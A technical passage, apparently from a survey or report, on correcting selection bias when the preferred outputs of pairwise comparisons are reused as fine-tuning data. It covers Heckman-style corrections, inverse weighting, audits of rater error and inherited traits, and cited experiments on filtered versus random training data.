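The Bradley-Terry model alone doesn't imply that the winner's excess is −ln P. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) compares choices under Gumbel errors with choices under their mirror image, which has a longer lower tail. For pairs, both assumptions give the same Bradley-Terry probabilities, because the errors affect who wins only through their difference, which has the same distribution in both cases. But under mirrored errors, the winner's excess is −(1 − P) ln(1 − P) / P. The table compares the excess under these two assumptions with the excess under normal errors of the same standard deviation.

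| Winner's predicted chance | Gumbel errors | Normal errors | Mirrored Gumbel errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.59 | 0.95 |

For an upset at 10%, the correction could be 2.30 or 0.95, and a developer can't tell which from pairwise comparisons alone, however many there are. The winners' scores can help because they show how quickly the excess rises as P falls. A developer who doesn't trust the Gumbel assumption could follow Dahl and estimate the excess directly as a function of P, which requires more data and a good exclusion restriction.

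### The randomly drawn opponent

The opponent is a natural candidate for the exclusion restriction, because a strong opponent lowers an output's chance of winning without changing its text. When the generator draws both outputs independently for the same prompt, each output's opponent is also random. Economists rarely have a variable this good. Whether a woman has children, for example, isn't random and might affect her wage in ways the economist hasn't considered.

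Suppose two winners have the same features, but one beat a weak opponent and the other beat a strong one. The second had a lower chance of winning, so the rater must have liked it more than its features predicted. If winners that beat strong opponents also score higher on average, the rater's unexplained judgement is reflected in the score, and the coefficient on −ln P measures how much.

Shared prompt difficulty can break this logic. On an easy prompt both outputs tend to be good, and on a hard one both tend to be bad, so strong opponents go with good winners even if the rater picks by coin flip. Two safeguards are possible:

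- If each prompt has several separate pairs, the developer can give every prompt its own intercept in the outcome equation and compare winners only within a prompt.
- If each prompt has one pair, the developer can draw more outputs from the generator, average their predicted rewards, and use only the opponent's deviation from that average. The average itself goes into the outcome equation as a measure of difficulty.

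Before any comparison takes place, the developer can check that the predicted rewards of the two outputs are uncorrelated within a prompt. A correlation would mean that the draws weren't independent, for example because the developer asked for a second answer that differed from the first, or chose close pairs to make the comparisons more informative.

Contrast effects are a more serious threat. A rater who has just compared a mediocre answer with a terrible one may grade the mediocre one too generously. The opponent then affects the score directly, which violates the restriction. A strong opponent also lowers the winner's grade through contrast while raising it through selection, so the two effects could cancel and the developer would conclude that there was no selection.

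To measure contrast, a developer could show the same output to some raters beside a strong opponent and to others beside a weak one, and have all of them grade it whether or not it wins. Any difference in the average grade is contrast. The simplest way to avoid contrast is to have someone grade the winner without seeing the opponent. But a new rater's grade doesn't contain the first rater's error, so the coefficient would measure something different.

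Other variables could serve as exclusion restrictions alongside the opponent. Some model judges favor the answer in a particular position, so randomizing the order can change which answer wins without changing either answer. Order is a weak exclusion restriction if the judge has little position bias. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, suggests using the annotator or batch that supplied each example. That can work when an output must reach a minimum grade, since some annotators are stricter than others. In a pairwise choice, an annotator's strictness applies equally to both answers, so it doesn't affect which one wins.

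#### How much the opponents must differ

The restriction is weak if a generator's answers to a prompt have similar predicted rewards, because the winner's chance of being preferred is then close to 50% whichever answer it is compared with. Suppose predicted rewards within a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the winner's score repeats the rater's impression. By a rough calculation, estimating the coefficient on −ln P with a standard error of 0.1 requires about 8,000 winners, compared with about 1,200 if the standard deviation is 1.

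A developer who controls the comparisons can strengthen the restriction by drawing opponents at random from models of very different quality. Very weak opponents are especially useful because an output that faces one wins almost every time, so −ln P is close to zero and these winners are nearly an unselected sample of the generator's outputs. Economists call this *identification at infinity*, and Toomet and Henningsen illustrate it in their guide to sampleSelection, an R package for fitting Heckman models.

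### What the correction should estimate

A more common remedy for selection bias is *inverse weighting*, which gives extra weight to items that had a low chance of entering the sample. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) show in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* that the exact weight for an item z is Pr[s = 1] / Pr[s = 1 | z]. With these weights, training on the sample has the same expected loss as training on the original population, if every item had some chance of selection.

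For winners, this correction removes too much. An output in a pair wins half the time on average, and a particular output y wins with probability a(y), so its weight is 1/(2a(y)). Multiplying the winner distribution 2p(y)a(y) by this weight gives p(y), the generator's distribution, which the developer could have sampled without a rater. In the three-grade example with a perfect rater, good answers get a weight of 0.56, fair ones 0.91 and bad ones 3.33, which returns the winners' shares of 36%, 55% and 9% to the generator's 20%, 50% and 30%.

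Inverse weighting makes sense when selection is unrelated to the quantity of interest. Chen and colleagues use weights to correct for comparisons that consumers rarely get to make, which removes the effect of exposure and leaves consumers' tastes. A rater's choice between two answers, by contrast, reflects both quality, which the developer wants to keep, and error.

The aim should therefore be to remove selection on error and keep selection on quality. Let a*(y) be the average win probability that output y would have if the rater made no errors. The distribution to aim for is 2p(y)a*(y), and the weight that produces it from the actual winners is

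a*(y) / a(y)

In the three-grade example, a rater who is right 75% of the time produces winners that are 28% good, 52.5% fair and 19.5% bad. Weights of 1.29, 1.05 and 0.46 correct these shares to 36%, 55% and 9%, the shares a perfect rater would produce.

This calculation is easy because the rater's errors are random and their rate is known. It is harder when the errors are systematic. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from a judge's preference for how it is presented, since either could explain why long answers keep winning. A method that claims to remove this preference relies on an assumption about how large it is. The paper also tested fifteen model judges and found a strong preference for wordy answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones.

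#### Splitting the unexplained judgement

Taken literally, Heckman's method estimates f, the average score of all outputs with the winner's features, including those that lost. This average is useful for predicting how good the generator's next answer will be, but it leaves out whatever the rater saw in the winning answer that the features don't capture.

Suppose the features predict quality without bias, and a fixed share k of the judgement they leave unexplained is real quality, while the rest is error. If the original rater also grades the winner, then on average the grade will be −ln P above the features' prediction, but the winner's true quality will be only k·(−ln P) above it. The usual correction subtracts the full −ln P from the grade, but it should subtract only (1 − k)·(−ln P).

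To estimate k, an independent expert can grade a random sample of the winners without seeing the first rater's grades. Once both sets of grades are on the same scale as the rewards, the estimate of k is the coefficient on −ln P in a regression of the expert's grades on the features and −ln P. This works only if the expert doesn't share the first rater's errors. If both overvalue a confident tone, that preference will look like quality in the regression.

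The value of k matters most for upsets. A winner that had a 10% chance of winning had a predicted reward 2.20 below the loser's. On average, the rater's impression was 2.30 above the prediction for the winner and 0.95 below it for the loser. If half of this unexplained judgement is real (k = 0.5), the winner gains 1.15 and the loser drops 0.47, but the loser is still 0.57 ahead. The winner is the better answer on average only if k is above about 0.68. This threshold is the same for mirrored Gumbel errors, because the two deviations swap sizes and their total is unchanged. With a less reliable rater, the developer would do better to use the losers of such upsets as demonstrations.

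### Unmeasured factors, normality and weak restrictions

Inverse weighting has another limit, which Heckman's method was designed to address. Weights can correct for differences in measured features, but two outputs with the same features get the same weight even if one won because of a large error. Howe tested how much this matters on simulated data in which the reasons for selection had a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in the outcome. Each method had to produce intervals containing 90% of new outcomes. The table shows what share they actually contained in regions where few data points were selected.

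| Method | Share of outcomes inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% |
| Inverse weighting with the exact selection probabilities | 43.1% |
| Heckman's two steps | 88.9% |
| Heckman's two steps, no exclusion restriction | 40.3% |

Weighting was worse than doing nothing. It gave the most influence to points that had been unlikely to enter the sample, and those points had entered because they had the largest errors. The same would happen if a developer weighted winners by the inverse of their chance of winning, as predicted from features. A winner with a 10% chance would get nine times the weight of one with a 90% chance, and its excess error is about 22 times as large.

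Howe's test favors Heckman's two-step method because the simulated errors were normally distributed, as the method assumes. Howe also used real data on house prices and wine quality, removing half of each dataset by a known rule. The two-step method again gave the best-calibrated intervals in the avoided regions, although the wine results were still poor.

The corrected predictions in the main experiment were off by 0.78 on average without the exclusion restriction and by 0.002 with it. Without the restriction, fitting both equations jointly by maximum likelihood still left the predictions off by 0.58. The intervals then contained 84.7% of outcomes, but only because they were wide. Howe also fitted the model to public tables of benchmark results, where researchers choose which results to report and no exclusion restriction is available. In 8 of 13 cases, the estimated correlation between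 the errors hit its limit of plus or minus 1, a typical sign that the data can't determine it.

Economists had reached similar conclusions from simulations. Puhani (1997), in *Foul or Fair?*, recommends checking whether the correction term is nearly linear in the other variables. If it is, an ordinary regression on the selected sample is the most robust of the simple methods. Yamagata and Orme (2005), in *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, found that in such cases maximum likelihood can falsely indicate severe selection bias when the errors are not normal. For winners, this near-linearity would arise if every output faced the same standard opponent, because −ln P would then depend only on the winner's own predicted reward.

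The correction can change conclusions a great deal. Barry, Gholipourshahraki and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)*, describe a study of intelligence scores from volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health database. Of the 11 regions of the genome significantly associated with the scores before the correction, only 3 remained so after it. The true associations are unknown, so the study does not show whether the corrected results are right.

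For texts, the outcome equation would probably be a neural network. Howe found that a flexible network trained jointly with the selection equation can absorb the correction, so that the estimated correlation falls toward zero. Holding that correlation at zero early in training solved the problem. The two-step version avoids it by fitting the selection equation first.

### Scoring the losers

A woman without a job has no wage to record, but someone can still grade a losing answer. If developers keep the losers and have both answers in each pair graded, the grades cover an unselected sample of the generator's outputs. An ordinary regression then estimates f without a selection equation, an exclusion restriction or an assumption about the error distribution. Grading a random tenth of the losers is enough if each one graded counts ten times. Inverse weighting is appropriate here because the developer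 set the probability that a loser would be selected for grading.

An independent rater needs to grade the winners afresh, because grades based on the same impressions that decided the comparison are still too high. The new grades are correct on average for each winner, so a developer who only wants to know how good the winners are doesn't need to grade the losers.

The proposed correction can't be made if the file contains only winners, because it needs each winner's predicted chance of winning, which depends on the opponent. The developer could estimate a(y) by drawing new opponents from the generator, but that wouldn't show whether the original win was an upset.

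Heckman's model is therefore useful mainly when the text of the losing outputs survives but nobody can obtain their scores. This can happen with users' own ratings. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the people who compare a model's answers are often the users who wrote the prompts. Suppose a user picks one of two answers and then rates how well it solved their problem. Months later, the developer can't ask the user how well the other answer would have worked, and an expert who doesn't know the user's situation can only guess.

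## Tests that show which distortion is present

If SFT on winners makes a model worse, the winners may have been poor answers, the rater may have chosen them by mistake, or the generator's habits may have caused the decline. Five tests can separate these causes. They are a proposal, because no published study appears to have run all five on reused winners, though several come close to the training comparison.

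| Test | Data needed | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Score winners again | Winners, fresh raters, the first scores if any exist | Poor winners from overrated ones |
| Regress fresh scores on −ln P | Fresh scores, predicted rewards of both outputs | Real quality from rater error in surprising wins |
| Count traits | Winners, losers, expert texts on the same prompts | Inherited traits from selected ones |
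| Train matched models | Pairs, expert demonstrations, several training runs | The effect of selection from that of imitating the generator |
| Group winners by opponent | Fresh scores, predicted rewards of both outputs | Quality from error, with fewer assumptions |

### Scoring the winners again

The developer gives a random sample of winning answers to raters who took no part in the original comparisons. The raters see each answer without its opponent or earlier score, and grade it on a fixed scale with a stated minimum for an acceptable answer. The developer should also mix in losing answers and answers from the model to be trained, so that raters can't assume every answer was a winner.

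The share of winners below the minimum measures how often the preferred output is still unacceptable, which a comparison alone can't show. If 60 of 400 winners fall below it, the estimate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 18.5%. *AI University* (2025) gives a small example from work on an assistant for an engineering course. Four advanced users compared two models' answers to real student questions and could reject both, which they did 12% of the time. If they had been forced to choose, each of those comparisons would have produced an unsatisfactory winner.

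If the first rater also gave scores, the fall in the winners' scores from the first judgement to the second measures the winner's curse. In the earlier example with equally spread quality and error, the fall would be 0.40 standard deviations. Stricter fresh raters would also produce a fall, but the two effects can be separated using the losers' scores, because rater error lowers the losers' first scores as much as it raises the winners'. If winners fall by 0.6 on the second judgement and losers rise by 0.2, selection accounts for 0.4 in each direction and the fresh raters are stricter by 0.2.

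Noise in the fresh scores makes the share of unacceptable winners look too large. Suppose the winners' true quality is normally distributed and the minimum acceptable quality is 1.5 standard deviations below their average, so 6.7% are unacceptable. A single fresh rater whose errors are as widely spread as the winners' quality would fail about 14% of them. Averaging four such raters lowers this to 9%.

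Audits of a filter may report its precision and recall, but the share of retained attempts that are defective also depends on how many were defective before filtering. *3DCodeFactory* (2026), on agents that build 3D scenes by writing code, describes a double-blind human check of a rubric filter. The filter caught 91.1% of defective attempts, and 87.2% of the attempts it rejected were defective. At those rates, about 9% of the retained attempts would be defective if half of all attempts were, and about 2% if a fifth were.

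### Whether surprising wins were deserved

A winner with a predicted chance P of winning must have impressed the rater by more than its features predict, on average by −ln P. Fresh scores show how much of that extra approval was justified. The developer fits

fresh score = a + b·r + c·(−ln P)

where r is the winner's predicted reward. Each prompt gets its own intercept a, or the regression includes a measure of the prompt's difficulty. The coefficient b shows how many points on the fresh raters' scale equal one unit of reward, so dividing c by b puts both judgements on one scale. A slope c/b near 1 means that surprising wins reflect real quality, and a slope near 0 means that they reflect rater error.

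Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 0.2, which gives a slope of 0.4. In the earlier example, the winner had a 10% chance of winning and a predicted reward 2.20 below the loser's. The winner now gains 0.92 reward units of real quality and the loser drops 0.38, which still leaves the loser 0.90 ahead. In an evenly matched pair, the winner is better by 0.55.

With a slope of 0.4, the two answers are equally good on average when the winner's predicted chance of winning was about 31%. Below that, the loser would usually make the better demonstration. The estimate needs a large sample to be useful, because a standard error of 0.1 gives the slope a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6, which corresponds to break-even chances from 42% down to 16%.

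The slope reveals only errors the reward model didn't predict. If the rater always overvalues length and the reward model has learned this, long answers win as expected, and the slope could be close to 1 even in a file full of overlong answers. Adding length to the regression would expose the problem, because a negative coefficient on length means fresh raters score long answers lower than the reward model does.

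A poorly calibrated reward model also distorts the slope. The developer can check calibration on pairs the reward model wasn't trained on, where outputs with a 70% predicted chance of winning should win about 70% of their comparisons. The formula −ln P assumes Gumbel errors, so a second fit with the mirrored version shows how much the slope depends on that assumption.

### Counting traits in winners, losers and expert texts

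In a trait audit, the developer counts how often a habit appears in the preferred answers, the rejected answers and expert answers to the same prompts. Suppose the shares are 5.95%, 4.05% and 0.1%. If one generator wrote both answers in every pair, its rate is the average of the first two shares, 5%. The habit is then 5.85 percentage points more common in the preferred answers than in the expert answers, of which 4.9 points are inherited from the generator and 0.95 points come from selection.

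In this example, about five sixths of the excess is inherited, so a stricter rater could do little to reduce the trait. The pairs in which only one answer has the trait show the rater's preference directly. They make up 9.5% of all pairs, and the answer with the trait wins 60% of them.

With 1,000 pairs, the inherited and selected parts each have a standard error of about half a point. The inherited part is clearly different from zero, but the selected part is only about two standard errors from it. Reducing the selected part's standard error to 0.2 points requires about 5,900 pairs.

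Selection can make a trait more common even if raters don't like the trait itself, because it may simply accompany accuracy. To check, the developer can rewrite answers to add or remove the trait and have raters compare the versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for lists and flattery.

Testing many traits creates a winner's curse in the audit itself. If a developer tests 500 traits that have no connection with winning, about 25 will still show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Choosing traits on half the pairs and measuring them on the other half removes this bias.

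The audit also misses traits that nobody thought to count. One remedy is to train two classifiers, one to tell winners from expert texts and one to tell winners from losers. If only the first succeeds, the traits that separate winners from expert texts are probably inherited.

### Training four matched models

The most direct test trains four copies of the same model. One learns from winners, one from a random member of each pair, one from losers and one from expert demonstrations. All four use the same prompts, number of examples and training settings, and the developer compares them with one another and with the starting model:

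- Winners against random members shows the effect of selection.
- Random members against the starting model shows the effect of imitating the generator.
- Experts against winners shows what the winners lack.
- Winners against losers also shows the effect of selection, but the difference should be about twice as large and so easier to detect, because half of the random members are winners.

Several studies from 2026 include parts of this design. The closest, *GraphForge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained an agent for office work on its own attempts at 462 tasks. For each task, one copy learned from the attempt that a judge scored highest out of up to four, and another learned from a random attempt. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) compares two versions of GLM-4.6, a large open model, after SFT on its own coding attempts, one on unfiltered attempts and the other on attempts that passed a filter,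 with 1,181 queries for each.

*3DCodeFactory* includes a similar comparison for its scene-building agents. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) ran one with an image generator in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) has one for examples of written reasoning.

| Study | Starting model | Random or unfiltered examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *daVinci-Agency*, average of five benchmarks | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
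| Su and colleagues, office tasks | 59.7 | 60.8 | 63.7 |
| *3DCodeFactory*, 27B model | 53.0 | 63.9 | 70.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, images that match the prompt | 0.678 | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | – | 69.0 | 69.5 |

#### Where selection helped

The largest effect is in *daVinci-Agency*, where unfiltered examples cut the average score from 0.405 to 0.205 and filtered ones raised it to 0.421. But the filter was much stronger than a pairwise choice. GLM-4.6 compared each attempt with the code human developers had written, and only attempts scoring at least 0.8 out of 1 passed. Attempts could also get feedback and up to three rounds of revision, so the filtered examples may have been improved as well as selected.

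Without the filter, performance also fell more than poor average quality would explain. In theory, a model that trains on its own unselected outputs should barely change, yet GLM-4.6's score fell from 0.157 to zero on Toolathlon, a test of tool use. Something else may have contributed, such as differences between the agent programs used in training and testing.

Su and colleagues give better evidence about selection itself, because both copies learned from the same tasks. On Workspace-Bench-Lite, the office benchmark in the table, the copy that learned from selected attempts scored 2.9 points higher than the other in one agent program and 1.2 points higher in another. On a spreadsheet benchmark, it scored 1.3 and 4.0 points higher. It also scored higher on GDPVal, a set of professional tasks, but those differences could be due to chance. The experiment used only tasks with at least one attempt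 that scored above 0.95, so it measures the effect of choosing among attempts, not the effect of dropping tasks.

In *3DCodeFactory*, filtered examples raised the 27B model's score by 17.1 points, while randomly chosen, unfiltered examples raised it by 10.8. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore came from imitating the generator. Without this comparison, a developer might have attributed the whole gain to the filter.

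#### Where it made no difference

The filter in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* kept the quarter of examples whose reasoning had the best structure. The researchers predicted that this quarter would beat a random one by more than 2 points, but the difference was 0.5 points, well within chance variation. Earlier comparisons between versions of their data had seemed to show that smaller sets worked better, but that pattern also disappeared with a random control.

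Xu and colleagues found no clear difference between selected and random images either, although using selection to choose among finished images at test time raised the score to 0.860. Their explanation starts from α, the chance that an image passes the filter. The distribution of accepted images differs from the generator's by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of −log α. A prompt with K attempts contributes an accepted image with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K, so the average information it adds is

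(1 − (1 − α)^K) · (−log α)

With four attempts, this is 0.11 for a prompt whose images pass 90% of the time, 0.65 at 50% and 0.18 at 1%. Selection hardly changes the images for easy prompts, and hard prompts seldom produce an accepted image. In this experiment, 19.6% of prompts produced none. A small difference between winners and random members can therefore mean that the prompts were too easy or too hard, even if the rater's judgement was sound.

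#### Choosing the control and the expert texts

The random arm has to be a random sample. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), on training coding agents, describes an "unfiltered" control, but for two of the three data sources the control contains only rejected examples, which makes it a loser arm. The third source had too few rejected examples, so 31.5% of its control came from the accepted set. The paper points out that including accepted examples understates the effect of selection, which is true if the intended comparison is with rejected examples. But the filter had accepted 59.3% of that source's examples, so a random control would have contained more accepted examples and shown a smaller effect.

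Expert demonstrations can do badly for reasons unrelated to their quality. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models separately on human solutions to mathematics problems, a larger model's solutions with wrong final answers, and its solutions with correct ones. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on a MATH test after training on the human solutions, 19% after the wrong ones and 23% after the correct ones. On GSM8K, it scored 29%, 40% and 38%, in the same order. Each figure is the highest test score at any point in training, so all of them are probably somewhat too high.

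Wrong answers appeared to be better demonstrations than expert ones. Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to wording, since human solutions are less like what the model would write and therefore harder to learn from. To test this, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MATH was 30% with the original human solutions, 37% with the paraphrases, and 34% with the larger model's correct solutions.

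*Weasel* (2026), on web agents, reports that SFT on expert reasoning from another source can leave a model worse than before training. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model's own reasoning worked better as training data than that of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. A developer could therefore add a fifth arm, in which the generator rewords the expert answers. If this arm does much better than the original expert arm, unfamiliar wording was lowering the expert arm's performance. But rewording also adds the generator's traits, so the original expert arm is still needed.

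A test's result can also reverse depending on which outcome it measures. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), SFT on incorrect reasoning gave the best final answers on one dataset, while SFT on correct reasoning gave more accurate intermediate steps. Testing whether preferred outputs teach bad reasoning therefore requires grading the intermediate steps.

### Winners over weak and strong opponents

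A simpler check on the −ln P regression is to take winners with similar predicted rewards and compare the fresh scores of those that beat weak opponents with the scores of those that beat strong ones. Suppose the weak opponents' predicted rewards are one unit below the winners' and the strong opponents' are one unit above. The winners then had a 73% predicted chance of beating the weak opponents and a 27% chance of beating the strong ones. The rater's unexplained approval should average 1.0 reward unit higher for winners that beat strong opponents. If 40% of that approval reflects quality, their fresh scores should be 0.4 units higher.

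If winners over weak opponents score lower than winners over strong opponents, the rater's surprising choices contain information about quality. If the two groups score the same, those choices are mostly error, provided the sample is large enough to show a difference. With 200 winners in each group and a standard deviation of 1.3 units, the standard error of the difference is 0.13. If winners over strong opponents score lower, the surprising choices favored some feature associated with worse answers, possibly flattery.

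If the first rater also scored the winners, the developer can divide the gap in the fresh scores by the gap in the first rater's scores. A fresh gap of 0.36 and an original gap of 0.9 again give 0.4. This calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but each winner's contrast with its opponent may have affected the first rater's scores.

The comparison is misleading unless the answers are matched on predicted reward. Answers that beat strong opponents tend to have high predicted rewards, so they would score higher even if the rater's unexplained approval were pure error. As in the regression, differences in prompt difficulty can also create a false gap.

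A placebo check can detect this kind of problem. The developer has new raters score a random sample of all outputs, both winners and losers. Because the generator drew opponents at random, an opponent's strength shouldn't predict these scores among outputs for the same prompt. If it does, the gap among winners may have the same cause.

### Errors that fresh raters repeat

Fresh scores reveal only the errors that the fresh raters don't share with the first rater. Suppose quality and the first rater's error have equal variance, and half of the error variance comes from a taste that the fresh raters share. If the first rater scored the winners 0.80 standard deviations above average, the fresh raters would score them 0.60 above, but their true quality would be only 0.40 above. The drop of 0.20 between the two scores would show only half of the 0.40 overstatement. In the regression on −ln P, the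 shared taste would be counted as quality, raising the slope from about 0.5 to about 0.75.

*Sample splitting*, or choosing with one part of the data and evaluating with another, has the same limit. It worked in Hu and Tang's experiment because the errors came from small samples, and held-out items had different errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that it can fail even with unlimited data. The paper studies decisions, such as where to settle refugees, in which planners estimate a model from past outcomes, choose the policy that looks best under it, and then use a model to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers reviewed from the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies this way.

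In a simple example, an outcome rises steadily from 0 as a treatment increases, peaks at 1 and then drops back to 0 at the maximum treatment. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at 99% of the maximum treatment, the line explains about 96% of the variation in outcomes. Yet its highest prediction is 0.995, at the maximum treatment, where the true outcome is 0. Fitting a new line to fresh data gives the same line and the same wrong prediction, because the error comes from the line's shape, which statisticians call *misspecification*, and not from chance.

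A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Flexible models usually need regularization, which limits how closely they fit the data, and Bastani and colleagues prove that regularization can create the same stable bias in finite samples. They also simulated refugee placement with 43 locations, in which no assignment could raise expected employment. When they evaluated assignments with a model, the estimated gains were still around 60%.

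Evaluating reused winners with a second reward model may not reveal a bias it shares with the model that selected them. Suppose longer answers are better up to a point and useless beyond it, and the comparisons contain few answers past that point. A reward model may learn that longer is always better, and so may a second one trained on fresh comparisons of the same kind. If the developer then selects with one and evaluates with the other, the longest answers will pass both. Human raters can also share a bias, for example if none of them checks citations.

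Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluation based on actual outcomes. In refugee placement, this means using past cases in which a random assignment happened to match the proposed one, and weighting each by how unlikely the match was. For winning outputs, a developer could run the code, look up the citations or ask users whether the advice worked. The trait audit also helps, because counting words or citations requires no judgement of quality. If winners average 317 words, losers 283 and expert answers 150, the audit reveals the raters' shared preference for length even when every rater approves of the winners.

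## Corrections to the data and the training

Most corrections address only one distortion. For example, having more raters judge each pair reduces random rater error, but if both answers are bad, the preferred one is still a bad demonstration.

| Distortion | Correction | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low absolute quality | Minimum score from independent raters | A grade for every winner | Drops hard prompts |
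| Low absolute quality | "Neither" labels | One more option for raters | Standards vary by prompt |
| Low absolute quality | Edited winners | Skilled editing | Faults the editor overlooks stay in |
| Low absolute quality | Expert demonstrations | Skilled writing | Unfamiliar wording |
| Rater error | Repeated judgements | More ratings | Shared biases stay in |
| Rater error | Shrinking scores | An estimate of the raters' error | Relies on an assumed spread of quality |
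| Rater error | Less weight on surprising wins | Both answers and a reward model | Loses some deserved wins |
| Inherited traits | Several generators | Access to other models | Brings in their traits too |
| Inherited traits | Trait filter | A list of traits | Related traits can grow |
| Inherited traits | Pairwise loss | The losing answers | Exaggerates traits raters like |

### Replacing winners that aren't good enough

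A developer can have independent raters grade the winners and discard those below a minimum. Like any filter, this can raise the win rate further than pairwise choice does, but it can't add answers the generator never writes. The cutoff also creates its own winner's curse. Suppose the winners' true quality and the new raters' errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The better-graded half of the winners are then graded 1.13 above the average winner, but their true quality is only 0.56 above it. To know how good the final file is, the developer needs to have a sample of the passing answers graded again.

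Raters can also reject bad pairs during the comparison. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) uses a version of the three-way choice proposed earlier, in which raters can reject every answer. A positive reward means an answer is acceptable for its prompt. The standard can differ between prompts, because people expect more precision from a factual answer than from a creative one.

In a test on movie-review text, ordinary best-of-n accepted more than twice as many inadequate answers at n = 32 as at n = 1. Adding the threshold cut these false acceptances by 70%. Rho and Lee used the threshold to choose answers for users, but it could also be used to choose SFT data. They suggest passing a prompt to a person when no answer is acceptable. When collecting demonstrations, that person could be an expert who writes the demonstration.

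Developers who collect "neither" labels may discard them. According to Rho and Lee, the developers of the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset used such a label only to exclude pairs. Discarding even some of these labels distorts the threshold for an acceptable answer. If a developer drops half of the pairs in which raters rejected both answers, every estimated reward rises by log 2, or 0.69. An answer that raters would accept only one time in three would then seem barely acceptable.

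Editing winners is usually less work than writing demonstrations from scratch, and an edit can add content that the generator never produces. In the painkiller example, only 1.99% of winners ask about kidney disease, even if raters always prefer answers that do. If editors add the question to half of the winners that lack it, the share rises to 51%. An edited answer also keeps most of the generator's wording, which may make it easier for a model to learn. But editors tend to fix only what they notice, so unwanted habits remain in the rest of the text.

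Expert demonstrations are most useful for prompts where every candidate failed. But if experts write only for those prompts, their style will appear mostly in answers to hard questions, and the model may learn to write like an expert only when a question looks hard. A few expert answers to ordinary prompts would reduce this risk.

#### Masking bad steps

Selection can also apply to parts of an output. A coding agent's failed attempt may contain many useful steps, and a successful one may contain mistakes. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step of 5,000 failed attempts. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the failed attempts and 5,000 successful ones, masking the steps labeled harmful. A masked step stays in the text the model reads but is left out of the loss, so the model can learn to recover from a mistake without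 learning to make it.

| Training data | Problems solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 30.9% |
| All attempts, no masking | 28.5% |
| All attempts, harmful steps masked in failed ones | 32.2% |
| All attempts, harmful steps masked in all | 29.4% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the gain of 1.3 points over ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3. But retraining with a different random seed changed results by about 1.1 points on average, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from models that Slinko and colleagues trained only on failed attempts. Three runs without masking averaged 28.5%, and two with masking averaged 29.7%.

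Labeling the failed attempts cost $660. The critic flagged only 28% of the steps that people marked as harmful, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These errors may explain why masking steps in successful attempts lowered the result, since most of those steps were worth copying.

### Reducing rater error

Averaging several raters' judgements reduces the errors that differ between raters. If quality and rater error have equal spread, the true quality of the higher-rated of two answers is on average 0.40 standard deviations above the generator's mean with one rater, and 0.50 with four. Perfect judgement would raise this only to 0.56.

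For the same number of ratings, rating more answers can be better than rating each answer more than once. With four ratings per prompt, the winner is 0.46 above the mean if two raters score each of two answers, and 0.73 above it if one rater scores each of four. The winner of four is also more overrated, by 0.73 compared with 0.23. These figures assume normal errors. Repeated ratings help more if errors are heavy-tailed or larger for bad answers.

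Shrinking moves a score toward the average to allow for error:

estimate = m + λ(score − m)

Here m is the generator's average quality and λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. In Smith and Winkler's use of this idea, described in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a decision-maker states in advance how the true values are likely to be distributed, combines this with the scores by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by the resulting estimates.

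Whether shrinking changes the winner depends on how precise the scores are. Suppose a generator's answers average 5 points, and both true quality and a single rater's error have a standard deviation of 1.

| Answer | Average score | Raters | λ | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| B, with equal precision | 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| B, with greater precision | 7 | 4 | 0.8 | 6.6 |

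If one rater scores each answer, both scores shrink by the same proportion and A still ranks first. The developer keeps the same text and learns only that its true score is probably 6.5, not 8. If four raters scored B, its score shrinks less, and B becomes the better choice. Shrinking can also change which answer ranks first when the answers come from generators with different averages, because each score moves toward its own generator's mean.

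The method depends on the assumed distribution of quality. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to this assumption after selection, and reduces this sensitivity by using a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment.

#### Surprising wins

Another option is to give less weight to winners that a reward model predicted would lose. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested a strict version that drops them. They ran DPO on half of the pairs and used the trained models to calculate the DPO loss on the other half, then repeated this with new splits. The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the winner being preferred, so a high loss marks an unlikely win. Training on only the pairs with lower loss, in order from lowest to highest, raised win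 rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% compared with ordinary DPO.

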